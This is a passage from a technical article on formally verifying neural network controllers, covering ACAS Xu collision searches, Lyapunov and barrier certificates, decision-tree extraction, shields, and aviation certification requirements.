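| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

Three programs solved every ACAS Xu query in at most 116 seconds per query, including the one for property 7 that Reluplex had failed to solve. They proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

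The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A typical query about an image classifier is whether small changes to one image can change its label, and some of the VGG-16 queries change only one pixel. A safety certificate has to hold over a controller's whole state space. No program proved any property in 45 queries about traffic-sign networks with one to two million parameters and weights that take only two values, though the winner found counterexamples to 36.

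The Lyapunov benchmark shows how an open-loop verifier can help prove a closed-loop claim. Its designers trained a small ReLU network to approximate the motion of a quadrotor in two dimensions, then combined it with the controller and the Lyapunov function V into one larger network. An open-loop verifier can then check whether V falls from one step to the next, because this is a property of the larger network's output. Each query covers the states in a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Two programs settled all 80 queries, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The other programs that got results found at most nine counterexamples and proved nothing. The designers had trained the controller and V with verification in mind, and the proofs apply to the network that approximates the quadrotor, not to the quadrotor's original equations.

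### Why the ten properties don't add up to safety

Property 3 holds in all 42 networks for which Katz and colleagues checked it. But in the situation it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft a little over 20 feet to the side. If the two are at the same height, a near mid-air collision is unavoidable whatever the network advises. To prevent it, the network would have had to advise a turn much earlier, in states the property doesn't cover.

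More properties of this kind could cover more states, but someone would still have to work out which advisories are safe in each state, which depends on how the aircraft move and what the networks advise in the following seconds. One inequality about the network was enough for the vancomycin controller because its plant model was so simple. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for ACAS Xu, so a proof has to account for the aircraft's motion and the networks' advisories together.

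### Reachable sets and accumulated error

Closed-loop reachability analysis computes the reachable sets one step at a time. Each set is usually an overestimate, and the next step starts from it, so the errors accumulate.

For example, suppose the scooter has the controller u = −0.7x and starts with a tilt of up to 0.1 in either direction. The software stores one range for the tilt and another for the torque, but not which torque goes with which tilt. The torque is at most 0.07 in size, so the software calculates that the next tilt is at most 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.07 = 0.19. Its limits for the three steps after that are 0.36, 0.69 and 1.30. After four steps the software can no longer rule out a fall, although the real tilt is by then below 0.01.

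Dividing the starting states into smaller pieces helps, but the width of each piece still grows by a factor of 1.9 per step. Halving the width along all five state variables therefore gains only about one more step and produces 32 times as many pieces.

Better methods preserve the link between tilt and torque. Star sets, for instance, describe a region by linear inequalities and carry the same underlying variables from step to step. Bak and Tran note that star sets give the exact reachable set for a linear plant with a ReLU controller, but require a lot of computation when the range of starting states is wide. A set splits in two whenever it lies across the point where a unit switches on, and the parts may split again at the next step.

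ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. Bak and Tran cite its 2021 report for work on systems with a single network and a small set of starting states. Other researchers had verified ACAS Xu in closed loop, but only for specific scenarios. The full system is harder to verify because it switches among 45 networks and must work across a wide range of speeds and directions.

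### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent all near mid-air collisions. They made assumptions that favor the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The own aircraft also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately.
- The sensors are perfect.
- The encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system becomes active.

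A real system would have to cope with much worse conditions, so one that fails under these assumptions has no general safety proof.

Rounding a neural network controller's inputs makes it easier to verify. Before each state goes into the network, software rounds the relative position, speeds and heading to the nearest point on a grid. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so software can run it on each one instead of reasoning about its weights. This works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few input variables.

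The search runs backwards in time:

1. Divide all the collision states into cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells, counting the five previous advisories and whether or not the aircraft are changing height relative to each other.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This step is exact, because the motion during a fixed turn is linear and reversible.
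3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states where the network really gives the advisory that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat. If no earlier states remain, the cell is unreachable. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found a path from a permitted start to a collision.
5. Replay that path without rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, use finer rounding and search again.

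Bak and Tran prove that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

It usually found collisions in the original system in less than a minute. In one collision, the own aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the slow aircraft can't get out of the way. A longer range might prevent this.

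In another case, the system itself causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the own aircraft, at 114 feet per second, is already moving away from the intruder's path. The starting values that Bak and Tran list imply that the two would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the system orders a right turn that takes the own aircraft back into the intruder's path. After 54 seconds of turning, they are 254 feet apart.

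A collision with a slower intruder, flying at 390 feet per second, points to a flaw in how the networks receive their inputs. Shortly before the collision, the intruder crosses directly behind the own aircraft, where its angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right at that moment, and Bak and Tran consider the jump in the angle the likely cause of the collision.

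### The proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With rounding to 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the search found no path to a collision. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the researchers found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

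The proof applies to the system with rounding, not to the original networks. An engineer could make it apply to a real aircraft by building the rounding into the software, which would probably reduce performance slightly. The network would then behave like the kind of large lookup table it was meant to replace, but would still use far less memory.

The range of speeds is also narrow, and 1,000 feet per second, about 680 miles per hour, is faster than most unmanned aircraft fly. The analysis checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, two aircraft could pass within 500 feet of each other and separate again between checks. The search would probably catch a similar encounter that began a fraction of a second earlier or later, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous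 time.

For comparison, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations in each of two settings, under the same assumptions. A batch contained 17.07 collisions on average when the aircraft were at the same height, and 0.07 when they were changing height relative to each other. A single batch in the second setting would therefore most likely have contained none.

| | Random simulation (150 million runs per setting) | Backward search |
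|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision, same height | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision, changing height | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in a collision, same height | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

The backward search shows that collisions are possible even when the own aircraft is flying faster than 500 feet per second. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe at those speeds. The search doesn't show how often such collisions would happen in real traffic, and neither do the simulations, because they drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range.

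At fixed speeds, the backward search appears to take much less processor time than forward analysis. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler collision avoidance system, with the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran used the backward search to prove the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two hours of processor time.

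### Bounds on the probability of failure

A yes-or-no analysis labels a system unsafe even if a collision would require a very unlikely series of events. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Katz, Julian and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure from each starting state.

They divide the state space into cells and use a verifier to find every action that the network could choose somewhere in each cell. If it could choose more than one, the software splits the cell, down to a minimum size. It then works backwards, as in the calculation of the ACAS Xu table, but assumes the worst wherever the cells leave room for doubt:

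P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max P(c′)

P(c) is the bound for cell c, and A(c) is the set of actions possible there. Each action has a finite number of outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, and the inner maximum is over all the cells c′ that outcome i could lead to. Cells that overlap the unsafe region have P = 1.

Suppose a robot on a slippery floor moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. From one cell, the intended move could end in a cell with a bound of 0.02 or in one with a bound of 0.10. One of the slips leads into a pit, and the other two lead to cells with a bound of 0. If the network can choose only this action, the starting cell's bound is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.17. Using smaller cells might show that the intended move always ends in the safer cell, lowering the bound to 0.114.

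Katz, Julian and colleagues applied the method to collision avoidance networks loosely based on ACAS X and obtained useful guarantees. Unlike a bound from testing, such a guarantee has no confidence level and can't miss a narrow region where the controller is faulty. But it depends on the probabilities pᵢ being correct. If pilots ignore advisories more often than in the model, the true risk may be higher than the bound.

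### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Most proofs treat a network as a formula on exact real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations and on the hardware. These tiny errors can invalidate a proof unless it leaves a margin, such as the scooter's allowance of 0.5.

Verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct answers. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

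The competition's organisers faced the same problem when they checked counterexamples. An input might break a property in the verifier but not in the standard software the organisers used to run the network. They accepted differences of up to 0.0001 in the output without penalty, but did not treat such a borderline counterexample as evidence against a verifier that had proved the property.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. In a verifier competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from nnenum. The winner gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Running several independent programs on the same query reduces this risk. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

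### State dimension, cameras and the plant model

Networks that compress lookup tables are the easiest of the three kinds of controller to verify. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, a known operating range and a table to compare it with, and software can check millions of cells. Even so, the attempt to prove the full closed-loop system safe failed because the system does allow collisions.

Networks from reinforcement learning are often small enough for an open-loop verifier, but their number of inputs is a bigger obstacle than their size. A grid with ten levels for each of the racing drone Swift's 31 inputs would have 10³¹ cells. Bound propagation doesn't need such a grid, but the VNN-COMP benchmarks for Lyapunov functions and safety certificates, which cover whole regions of a controller's states, have at most six state variables. By comparison, the plasma controller took about 90 measurements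 as input.

Networks trained on demonstrations often use a camera. A verifier can prove that small changes to one image leave the steering almost unchanged. To prove that a car stays on the road, someone would have to define every image the camera could produce from every position, in all weather and light. The taxiing benchmark at VNN-COMP avoids this by putting an image-generating network in front of the controller. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine programs settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs. These proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so a shadow or puddle missing from those images could still mislead the controller.

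Every closed-loop proof also needs a plant model. Engineers who train a controller in a simulator can try using the simulator's model, though verification software may not be able to handle its equations. Those who train a controller to imitate a human driver may have no model, since behavior cloning doesn't require one.

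## Building a certificate or a safeguard into the design

Verifying a finished network often ends in a counterexample or a timeout, because nothing in its training made it safe or easy to check. Engineers can instead train the controller and its proof together, or copy the network into a form that software can check more easily. They can also leave the network unverified and add a simple controller that overrides it when necessary.

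### The learner-verifier loop

For the scooter, the Lyapunov function V(x) = x² was easy to guess. For more complicated plants, a second neural network can serve as V, and engineers train it alongside the controller. At each sampled state x, the training loss is

max(0, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) + δ)

The loss is zero if V falls by at least δ in one step. If it isn't zero, training can lower it by changing the controller, V or both.

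Zero loss on the samples proves nothing about the states between them, so a verifier has to check the rest:

1. Sample states from the region of interest and train both networks until the loss is zero on every sample.
2. Have a verifier search the whole region for a state where V fails to fall.
3. If the verifier proves that there is no such state, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the state it found to the samples, often with some of its neighbors, and go back to step 1.

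The scooter network goes wrong at tilts between 0.900 and 0.902. A batch of 1,000 random tilts has about a 37% chance of missing that range, and if it does, the loss with V(x) = x² and δ = 0 is zero. A verifier would find a tilt in the range, where V rises from about 0.81 to 1.40, and retraining on that tilt and its neighbors should remove the fault.

The loop of retraining and checking may never finish, since each round of retraining can create new violations. If it does finish, the proof depends only on the final check, not on the quality of the training.

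In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues credit the joint training of controller and Lyapunov function to *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), by Chang, Roohi and Gao. Chang, Roohi and Gao used dReal as their verifier. It is an SMT solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and numerical conditions).

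A barrier function B can take the place of V. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) add up penalties for starting states where B is positive, unsafe states where B isn't positive, and states near B = 0 where B isn't falling. In continuous time, B only has to be falling at B = 0, because a trajectory must cross that boundary to become unsafe. Their running example is a car at constant speed that starts within 1 unit of a line and has to stay within 5. The system has two state variables, and the controller has just five hidden units. The trained controllers were usually safe but sometimes performed poorly, such as by failing to settle. The three penalties don't reward good performance, so Zhao and colleagues added terms for stability.

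Certified training puts the verifier's bound for a whole box of states into the loss, whereas counterexamples correct a network at single states. If the bound stays too loose, the method splits the box. This trains the network to be easy to verify as well as safe. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) cites a 2026 paper on certified training with branch and bound, but builds on the counterexample loop.

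### From a decreasing V to a certified region

Ledesma Martin and Pauli found that training both networks from random weights often fails. They therefore first train the controller to copy a linear controller calculated from a simplified version of the plant. They then train V with the controller fixed, and finally train the two together. A fast gradient search supplies counterexamples during training, and the slower verifier checks the result at the end of each round.

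They also choose the form of V so that part of the proof comes for free. In their most successful design,

V(x) = ½ |G(x) − G(0)|²

where G is a network built so that moving its input by some distance always moves its output by at least half that distance and at most twice. V is therefore zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights. The verifier only has to check that V falls. On a pendulum, this design passed in the first round in all five runs, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average.

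Even when V falls at every state in a box, the plant can leave the box, because V may be lower just outside. The software therefore finds the lowest value c* of V in a border around the box, wide enough to contain every state outside the box that the plant could reach from inside it in one step. From any state in the box with V below c*, the next state has a lower V, so it can't be in the border and must be in the box. The certified region is the part of the box where V is below c*. For the pendulum, it averaged 23% of the box that the verifier had checked.

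The software can then enlarge the region, without retraining, by checking successive rings of states around the box. The table gives averages over five runs. The areas are in the plane of the two state variables, and the total time includes training.

| Plant (two state variables) | Form of V | Area before expansion | Area after expansion | Time to verify expansion | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
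| Pendulum | Structured network | 132 | 821 | 137 s | 259 s |
| Pendulum | Quadratic formula | 60 | 324 | 120 s | 159 s |
| Car following a circle | Structured network | 13.6 | 24.2 | 22 s | 156 s |
| Car following a circle | Quadratic formula | 12.1 | 55.8 | 35 s | 73 s |

For the car, the traditional quadratic formula gave a larger final region than the neural Lyapunov function in less than half the time, so the neural function isn't always the better choice. The pendulum's motor was about eight times as strong as needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, which presumably made a large region easier to achieve. The proofs leave out a small neighborhood of the resting point, where V changes too little for reliable calculation, so they show that the plant gets close to the resting point but not that it settles there exactly.

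Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, also allow for disturbances by requiring V to fall even under the worst disturbance within a known limit. On their own pendulum, with two state variables, the certified region covered 72% of the states considered, compared with 29% for Chang, Roohi and Gao's method and 23% for a linear controller. For a vehicle following a path, also with two state variables, the figures were 62%, 44% and 51% respectively.

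The speed of verification has improved even more. For the pendulum, Wei and colleagues verified that V falls in 0.7 seconds on a graphics card. With dReal, the solver from 2019, the same check took about 16 minutes for some of the trained networks and more than an hour for others. But the time still grows steeply with the number of state variables:

| Plant | State variables | Time to verify that V falls |
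|---|---|---|
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

Going from six variables to eight multiplied the time by almost 70. If the time keeps growing at a similar rate, the racing drone's 31 inputs would be far too many to handle.

An allowance for disturbances can also cover errors in the plant model, if engineers know how large those errors can be. Wei and colleagues write that the guarantee is then "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself". If the bound holds with 99% confidence, so does the guarantee. They leave open how to find this bound.

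### Docking a spacecraft with five controllers

Mandal and colleagues applied the loop to a controller trained with reinforcement learning. Their simulated spacecraft has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. It must dock with another spacecraft while keeping to a speed limit that falls from about 0.22 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres to 0.20 at the end.

Networks trained by reinforcement learning alone docked reliably but did not reliably obey the limit. Each network was tested in 4,000 simulated approaches. One with two layers of 32 units was safe in 5% of them, one with 64 units per layer in 100%, and one with 200 units per layer in 92%. An even smaller network was always safe but docked only 10% of the time.

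To prove safety and docking together, the researchers trained a function V with three properties:

- V is at most β at every starting state.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state, where α is larger than β.
- Wherever V is at most β and the spacecraft hasn't docked, V falls by at least ε in the next step.

V starts at or below β and keeps falling, so the spacecraft never reaches an unsafe state. V also has a minimum, so it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. This guarantee is weak on timing, because with ε = 10⁻⁷, V could take ten million steps to fall by 1. In simulation, however, most of the networks docked within about 60 steps.

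The plain loop succeeded only once, for the smallest set of starting positions. It worked better when the researchers fixed V by hand in the docking zone and in the unsafe states, so that the network only had to learn the values in between. But this version still did not succeed for larger areas within the 12-hour limit.

They then divided the task among several controllers. One controller docks from nearby. The next starts further out, and its goal is to reach any state where the first controller's V guarantees docking. A simple rule selects the controller for the current state.

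| Starting positions | Controllers | Successful runs | Average time for training and verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 4 m wide | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| Square 6 m wide | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| Square 6 m wide | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.6 hours |
| Square 22 m wide | 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.7 hours |

For the versions with several controllers, the times count only the fastest run of each earlier stage.

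The researchers also had to simplify the original benchmark, in which the spacecraft starts 150 metres away. They cut the hidden layers from 256 units to 20 and removed two inputs, the speed and the speed limit, because these depend nonlinearly on the state. The proof gives a closed-loop guarantee for a reinforcement learning controller, but it covers only starts up to 11 metres away in each direction, a much smaller task than the original benchmark.

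### Proof for a limited number of steps

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, aim for a weaker guarantee that is easier to obtain. They extend constrained reinforcement learning by requiring that the controller provably stay safe for the first K steps from every state in a chosen starting set.

During training, a verifier calculates a box that contains the reachable set after k steps, and the loss penalises any overlap between that box and an unsafe region. For an obstacle between positions a and b, and a box from l to h, the penalty is

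max(h − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

If the obstacle lies between 4 and 5 metres and the box reaches from 3 to 4.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The drone may never actually get past 3.9 metres, in which case the part of the box beyond that is an overestimate. Training lowers the penalty whether the overlap is real or due to overestimation, so it favors controllers whose behavior the verifier can bound tightly.

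Training starts with a one-step horizon and gradually lengthens it. The software keeps a list of starting regions that came close to failing at earlier steps, so that training for step 40 doesn't undo the proof for step 10. If one controller can't cover the whole starting set, the software trains additional controllers and assigns each starting state to one of them. Lane following needed one controller, vehicle avoidance needed two, and the two-dimensional quadrotor needed up to four.

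Wu and colleagues compared the results with five other methods for safe reinforcement learning:

| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Most steps proved, other methods | Reward | Highest reward, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Quadrotor in 2D, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
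| Quadrotor in 2D, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

A full episode lasted 500 steps, so the proof for the three-dimensional quadrotor covers only the first 3% of it. The evidence for the rest is statistical. In each task, the researchers simulated 10 million random starts without a violation, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate in the simulator below 0.3 per million. The simulator is a neural network that approximates the vehicle's motion, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation error.

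### Certificates proposed by a language model

The functions V and B don't have to be neural networks, and they can come from any source as long as someone can check them. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes the function as a formula, along with a formula for the controller if the plant needs one. The software turns the proof into a list of statements and tests them on sample states. SMT solvers then try to prove each statement. Those they can't settle go to Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. The language model writes the Lean proofs and revises them when Lean rejects them. If a statement is found to be false or remains unproved, the model proposes a new function.

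One example has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The plant starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Each control must lie between −1 and 1. The language model proposed

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

W is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. All starting states are inside the circle, and the disc is entirely outside, since its nearest point is about 1.83 from the origin. The controls never exceed 0.5 in size. SMT solvers proved these statements. What remained was to show that W rises everywhere on the circle, so that the plant can't cross it. There,

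dW/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

The only solver that could handle the cosine without limits on the variables ran out of time. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, by bounding the terms separately:

1. On the circle x₁² and x₂² are at most 1 and add up to 1, so the first two terms are at least x₁² + x₂² = 1.
2. The product x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 in size and its factor at most 1.4, so the third term is at least −0.7.
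3. The last term is never negative, because 1 + cos x₁ isn't.

So dW/dt is at least 0.3, and the plant stays inside the circle forever.

Cao and colleagues tested the system on 105 problems, 25 of them with five or more state variables. It solved 81, compared with 57 using only SMT solvers and 60 using only Lean. Checking a successful function took 2.5 seconds on average for polynomial systems and about four minutes for the others.

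They also rechecked proofs from five older methods. Of the 51 problems that at least one of these methods could handle, the methods solved 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those results held without concessions such as numerical tolerances or a gap around the resting point. LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51 without such concessions.

The solvers and Lean check everything, so a mistake by the language model can't produce a false proof. But even a correct proof is useless if the plant's equations are wrong. The method also doesn't certify a network that someone has already trained, because its controllers are short formulas. It can replace a network when a formula is good enough.

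### Copying the network into a decision tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama train a decision tree to imitate the neural network, then deploy the tree instead. The tree produced by their method, VIPER, tests a series of conditions, such as whether the ball is left of position 12, to choose an action. Each action applies to a box of states, so a small tree divides the state space into a few simple pieces, and an SMT solver can analyze all of them.

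VIPER works like DAgger, with the network as the expert and the tree as the copy, but it gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. It measures that harm by the gap between the network's estimated scores for the best and worst actions. This produces much smaller trees. In the video game Pong, a tree needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger.

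Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the real Pong, so they proved their decision tree controller safe in a simplified version with five state variables, in which a paddle keeps a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. They showed that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again, so the tree never loses.

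The first tree had 31 nodes and played 50 test games perfectly, but the verifier found a way for it to lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found that they could fix this either by adding a question at the top of the tree or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof assumes bounces without friction and a minimum vertical speed for the ball.

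None of this proves anything about the network. The network didn't have the tree's fault, but Bastani and colleagues say they have "no way of knowing" whether it has others. This doesn't matter if engineers deploy the tree and discard the network, but if they deploy the network because it scores higher, the proof doesn't cover the controller they are using.

A tree can also inherit a weakness from its teacher. For a pole balanced on a cart, with four state variables, both the network and its tree earned a perfect reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. The researchers had to switch to a teacher from classical control theory that is stable near the upright position. They then proved that the new tree brings the pole to rest if all four variables start within 0.03 of the target. The proof took 3.9 seconds and applies to a polynomial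 approximation of the plant.

### A backup controller and a switching rule

The remaining approach leaves the network unchanged and adds a second, simpler controller that has a safety proof. At every step, a rule determines which of the two controls the machine. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a shield. The check on planned actions that Hose and colleagues added to their quadrotor works similarly.

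For the scooter, the backup can be u = −0.7x, which halves the tilt at each step. Suppose gusts can move the tilt by up to 0.1 per step. The rule is:

1. Measure the tilt x and get the torque u from the network.
2. Predict the next tilt without wind, p = 1.2x + u.
3. If p is between −0.9 and 0.9, apply u.
4. Otherwise apply −0.7x.

If the tilt is between −1 and 1, it stays in that range after the next step. When the network acts, the new tilt is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 in size. When the backup acts, it is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. By induction, the scooter never leaves the safe set.

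The network's faulty strip now does no harm. At a tilt of 0.901, the network outputs a torque of +0.1, for a predicted tilt of 1.18. The rule replaces this torque with −0.63, which reduces the tilt to 0.45 before any wind. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds for a network of any size, even one that uses a camera, and still holds after retraining.

Instead, the guarantee depends on everything that the rule uses:

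- **The safe set.** If the board touches the ground at a tilt of 0.8 instead of 1, the rule permits a fall.
- **The plant model.** If a heavier rider raises the growth factor to 1.8, the backup itself fails.
- **The sensors.** If the sensor reads 0.2 too low, a true tilt of 0.9 looks like 0.7. With zero torque from the network, the rule predicts 0.84 and accepts, but the real tilt becomes 1.08.

Engineers can allow for known errors by switching to the backup earlier. If the measured tilt can be wrong by 0.05 and the growth factor by 0.1, the prediction can be off by 1.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.16, so the limit on p must drop from 0.9 to 0.74. The backup still has some margin, since its worst case is a tilt of about 0.74.

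The backup must also be physically able to recover. Suppose the motor can supply a torque of at most 0.15. At a tilt of 0.8 the scooter hasn't fallen yet, but even at full torque the next tilt is 0.81, and a fall is certain. A motor with maximum torque U can hold a tilt x against the worst gust only if

1.2x − U + 0.1 ≤ x, or x ≤ 5(U − 0.1)

For U = 0.15 the limit is 0.25, so the rule has to keep the scooter within a quarter of the range in which it is still upright. For a plant with many state variables, finding this smaller set is the hard part, and engineers may need the learner-verifier loop to find it.

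### What the guarantee costs

The most visible drawback is usually a smaller operating region. The proof for the spacecraft covers starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction instead of 150 metres, and the proof for the balanced pole covers deviations of 0.03.

Performance can suffer as well. In lane following, the verified controller earned 44% less reward than the best unverified one. In vehicle avoidance, though, the verified controller earned the highest reward of all. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it needed 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues report no safety proof for it.

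A shield that switches to its backup too cautiously can make the ride jerky. Suppose the scooter's network increases the forward tilt by 0.2 at each step to accelerate, and the limit on p is 0.74. From a tilt of 0.6, the next step would reach 0.8, so the backup cuts the tilt to 0.3. The network then raises the tilt to 0.5 and 0.7. The next step would reach 0.9, so the backup cuts the tilt to 0.35. A gentler shield changes the torque only enough to bring p down to exactly 0.74, and the same proof applies. Engineers also have to decide whether to train the network with the shield in place. If they do, the network never crashes during training, so nothing teaches it to avoid the edge of the safe region unless the reward includes a penalty for each override.

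These drawbacks look smaller to a buyer. In lane following, the unverified controllers broke a safety limit from at most one starting state in 1,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day from similar starts could therefore have up to ten violations a day, and nobody would know in advance on which trips. The verified controller scores lower, but its owner knows where the guarantee applies and can plan around it. For example, a conventional controller could bring the spacecraft to within 11 metres and then hand over to the verified one.

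The argument works only if something keeps the machine inside the region the proof covers. This is easier for a spacecraft, whose operator can usually choose where the final approach begins, than for a car, which has to react to other drivers. A cautious car controller that brakes too often may also cause accidents that its proof doesn't cover.

Sometimes it is better to change the machine. For Pong, making the paddle one unit longer was enough. The scooter can recover from a tilt x if x ≤ 5(U − 0.1), where U is the motor's maximum torque, so doubling U from 0.15 to 0.3 raises the largest recoverable tilt from 0.25 to 1. A somewhat more expensive motor would therefore remove most of the reason to restrict the network.

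## What aviation regulators accept as evidence

An aviation authority has to approve a new controller before an aircraft can carry it. The industry calls this approval certification, but it doesn't require a safety certificate in the mathematical sense. Authorities look mostly at how the developers worked: whether they stated what the system must do, checked that it does so and corrected the errors they found. They expect more of this work where a failure could do more damage. A glossary from The Air Current, an aviation news service, lists five levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety.

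### From requirement to line of code

For flight software, American and European authorities accept the same standard, called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. It rests on what Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, call "requirement to line of code engineering practice". If the scooter's controller were ordinary software, its developers would:

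1. Write a requirement, such as "when the tilt is above 0.5, the torque shall be −0.35".
2. Write the code, and record which requirement each part of it serves.
3. Derive tests from the requirement, such as checking the torque at a tilt of 0.7.
4. Run the tests and measure which parts of the code they have executed.

Suppose a programmer left in a line that outputs +0.1 for tilts between 0.900 and 0.902. A reviewer would find that the line serves no requirement. The tests would probably never trigger it, so the measurement in step 4 would also reveal it. The developers could find the fault without testing a tilt of 0.901.

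A neural network with only four units can produce the same fault, and none of its weights corresponds to a requirement. Its program does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a test at any tilt executes all of the code and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can give 100% coverage. Tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage would each have exposed the faulty line, but neither can expose the fault in the network. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts this, writing in its *Technical Discipline* statement on machine learning that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

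The conventional process leaves little room for software behavior that no requirement calls for, and a trained network has no equivalent protection. The process still doesn't prove that software is correct, because a line of code can serve a requirement, pass its test and give a wrong result for another input.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a substitute called learning assurance. Developers have to supply evidence about the data and the training, because nobody can trace the network's behavior to written rules. In its 2021 draft, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA identified the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on sampled data will perform adequately on new data in operation.

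EASA arranges the work in a W shape. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. The W adds another V for learning. In outline, developers:

1. State the requirements, and define the *operational design domain*, which is the range of conditions the network has to handle.
2. Collect data that cover this domain, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
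3. Train the network, recording the data, settings and tools behind each version.
4. Measure its performance on independent data, test its response to noise and unusual inputs, and calculate a bound on how much worse it could do on new data.
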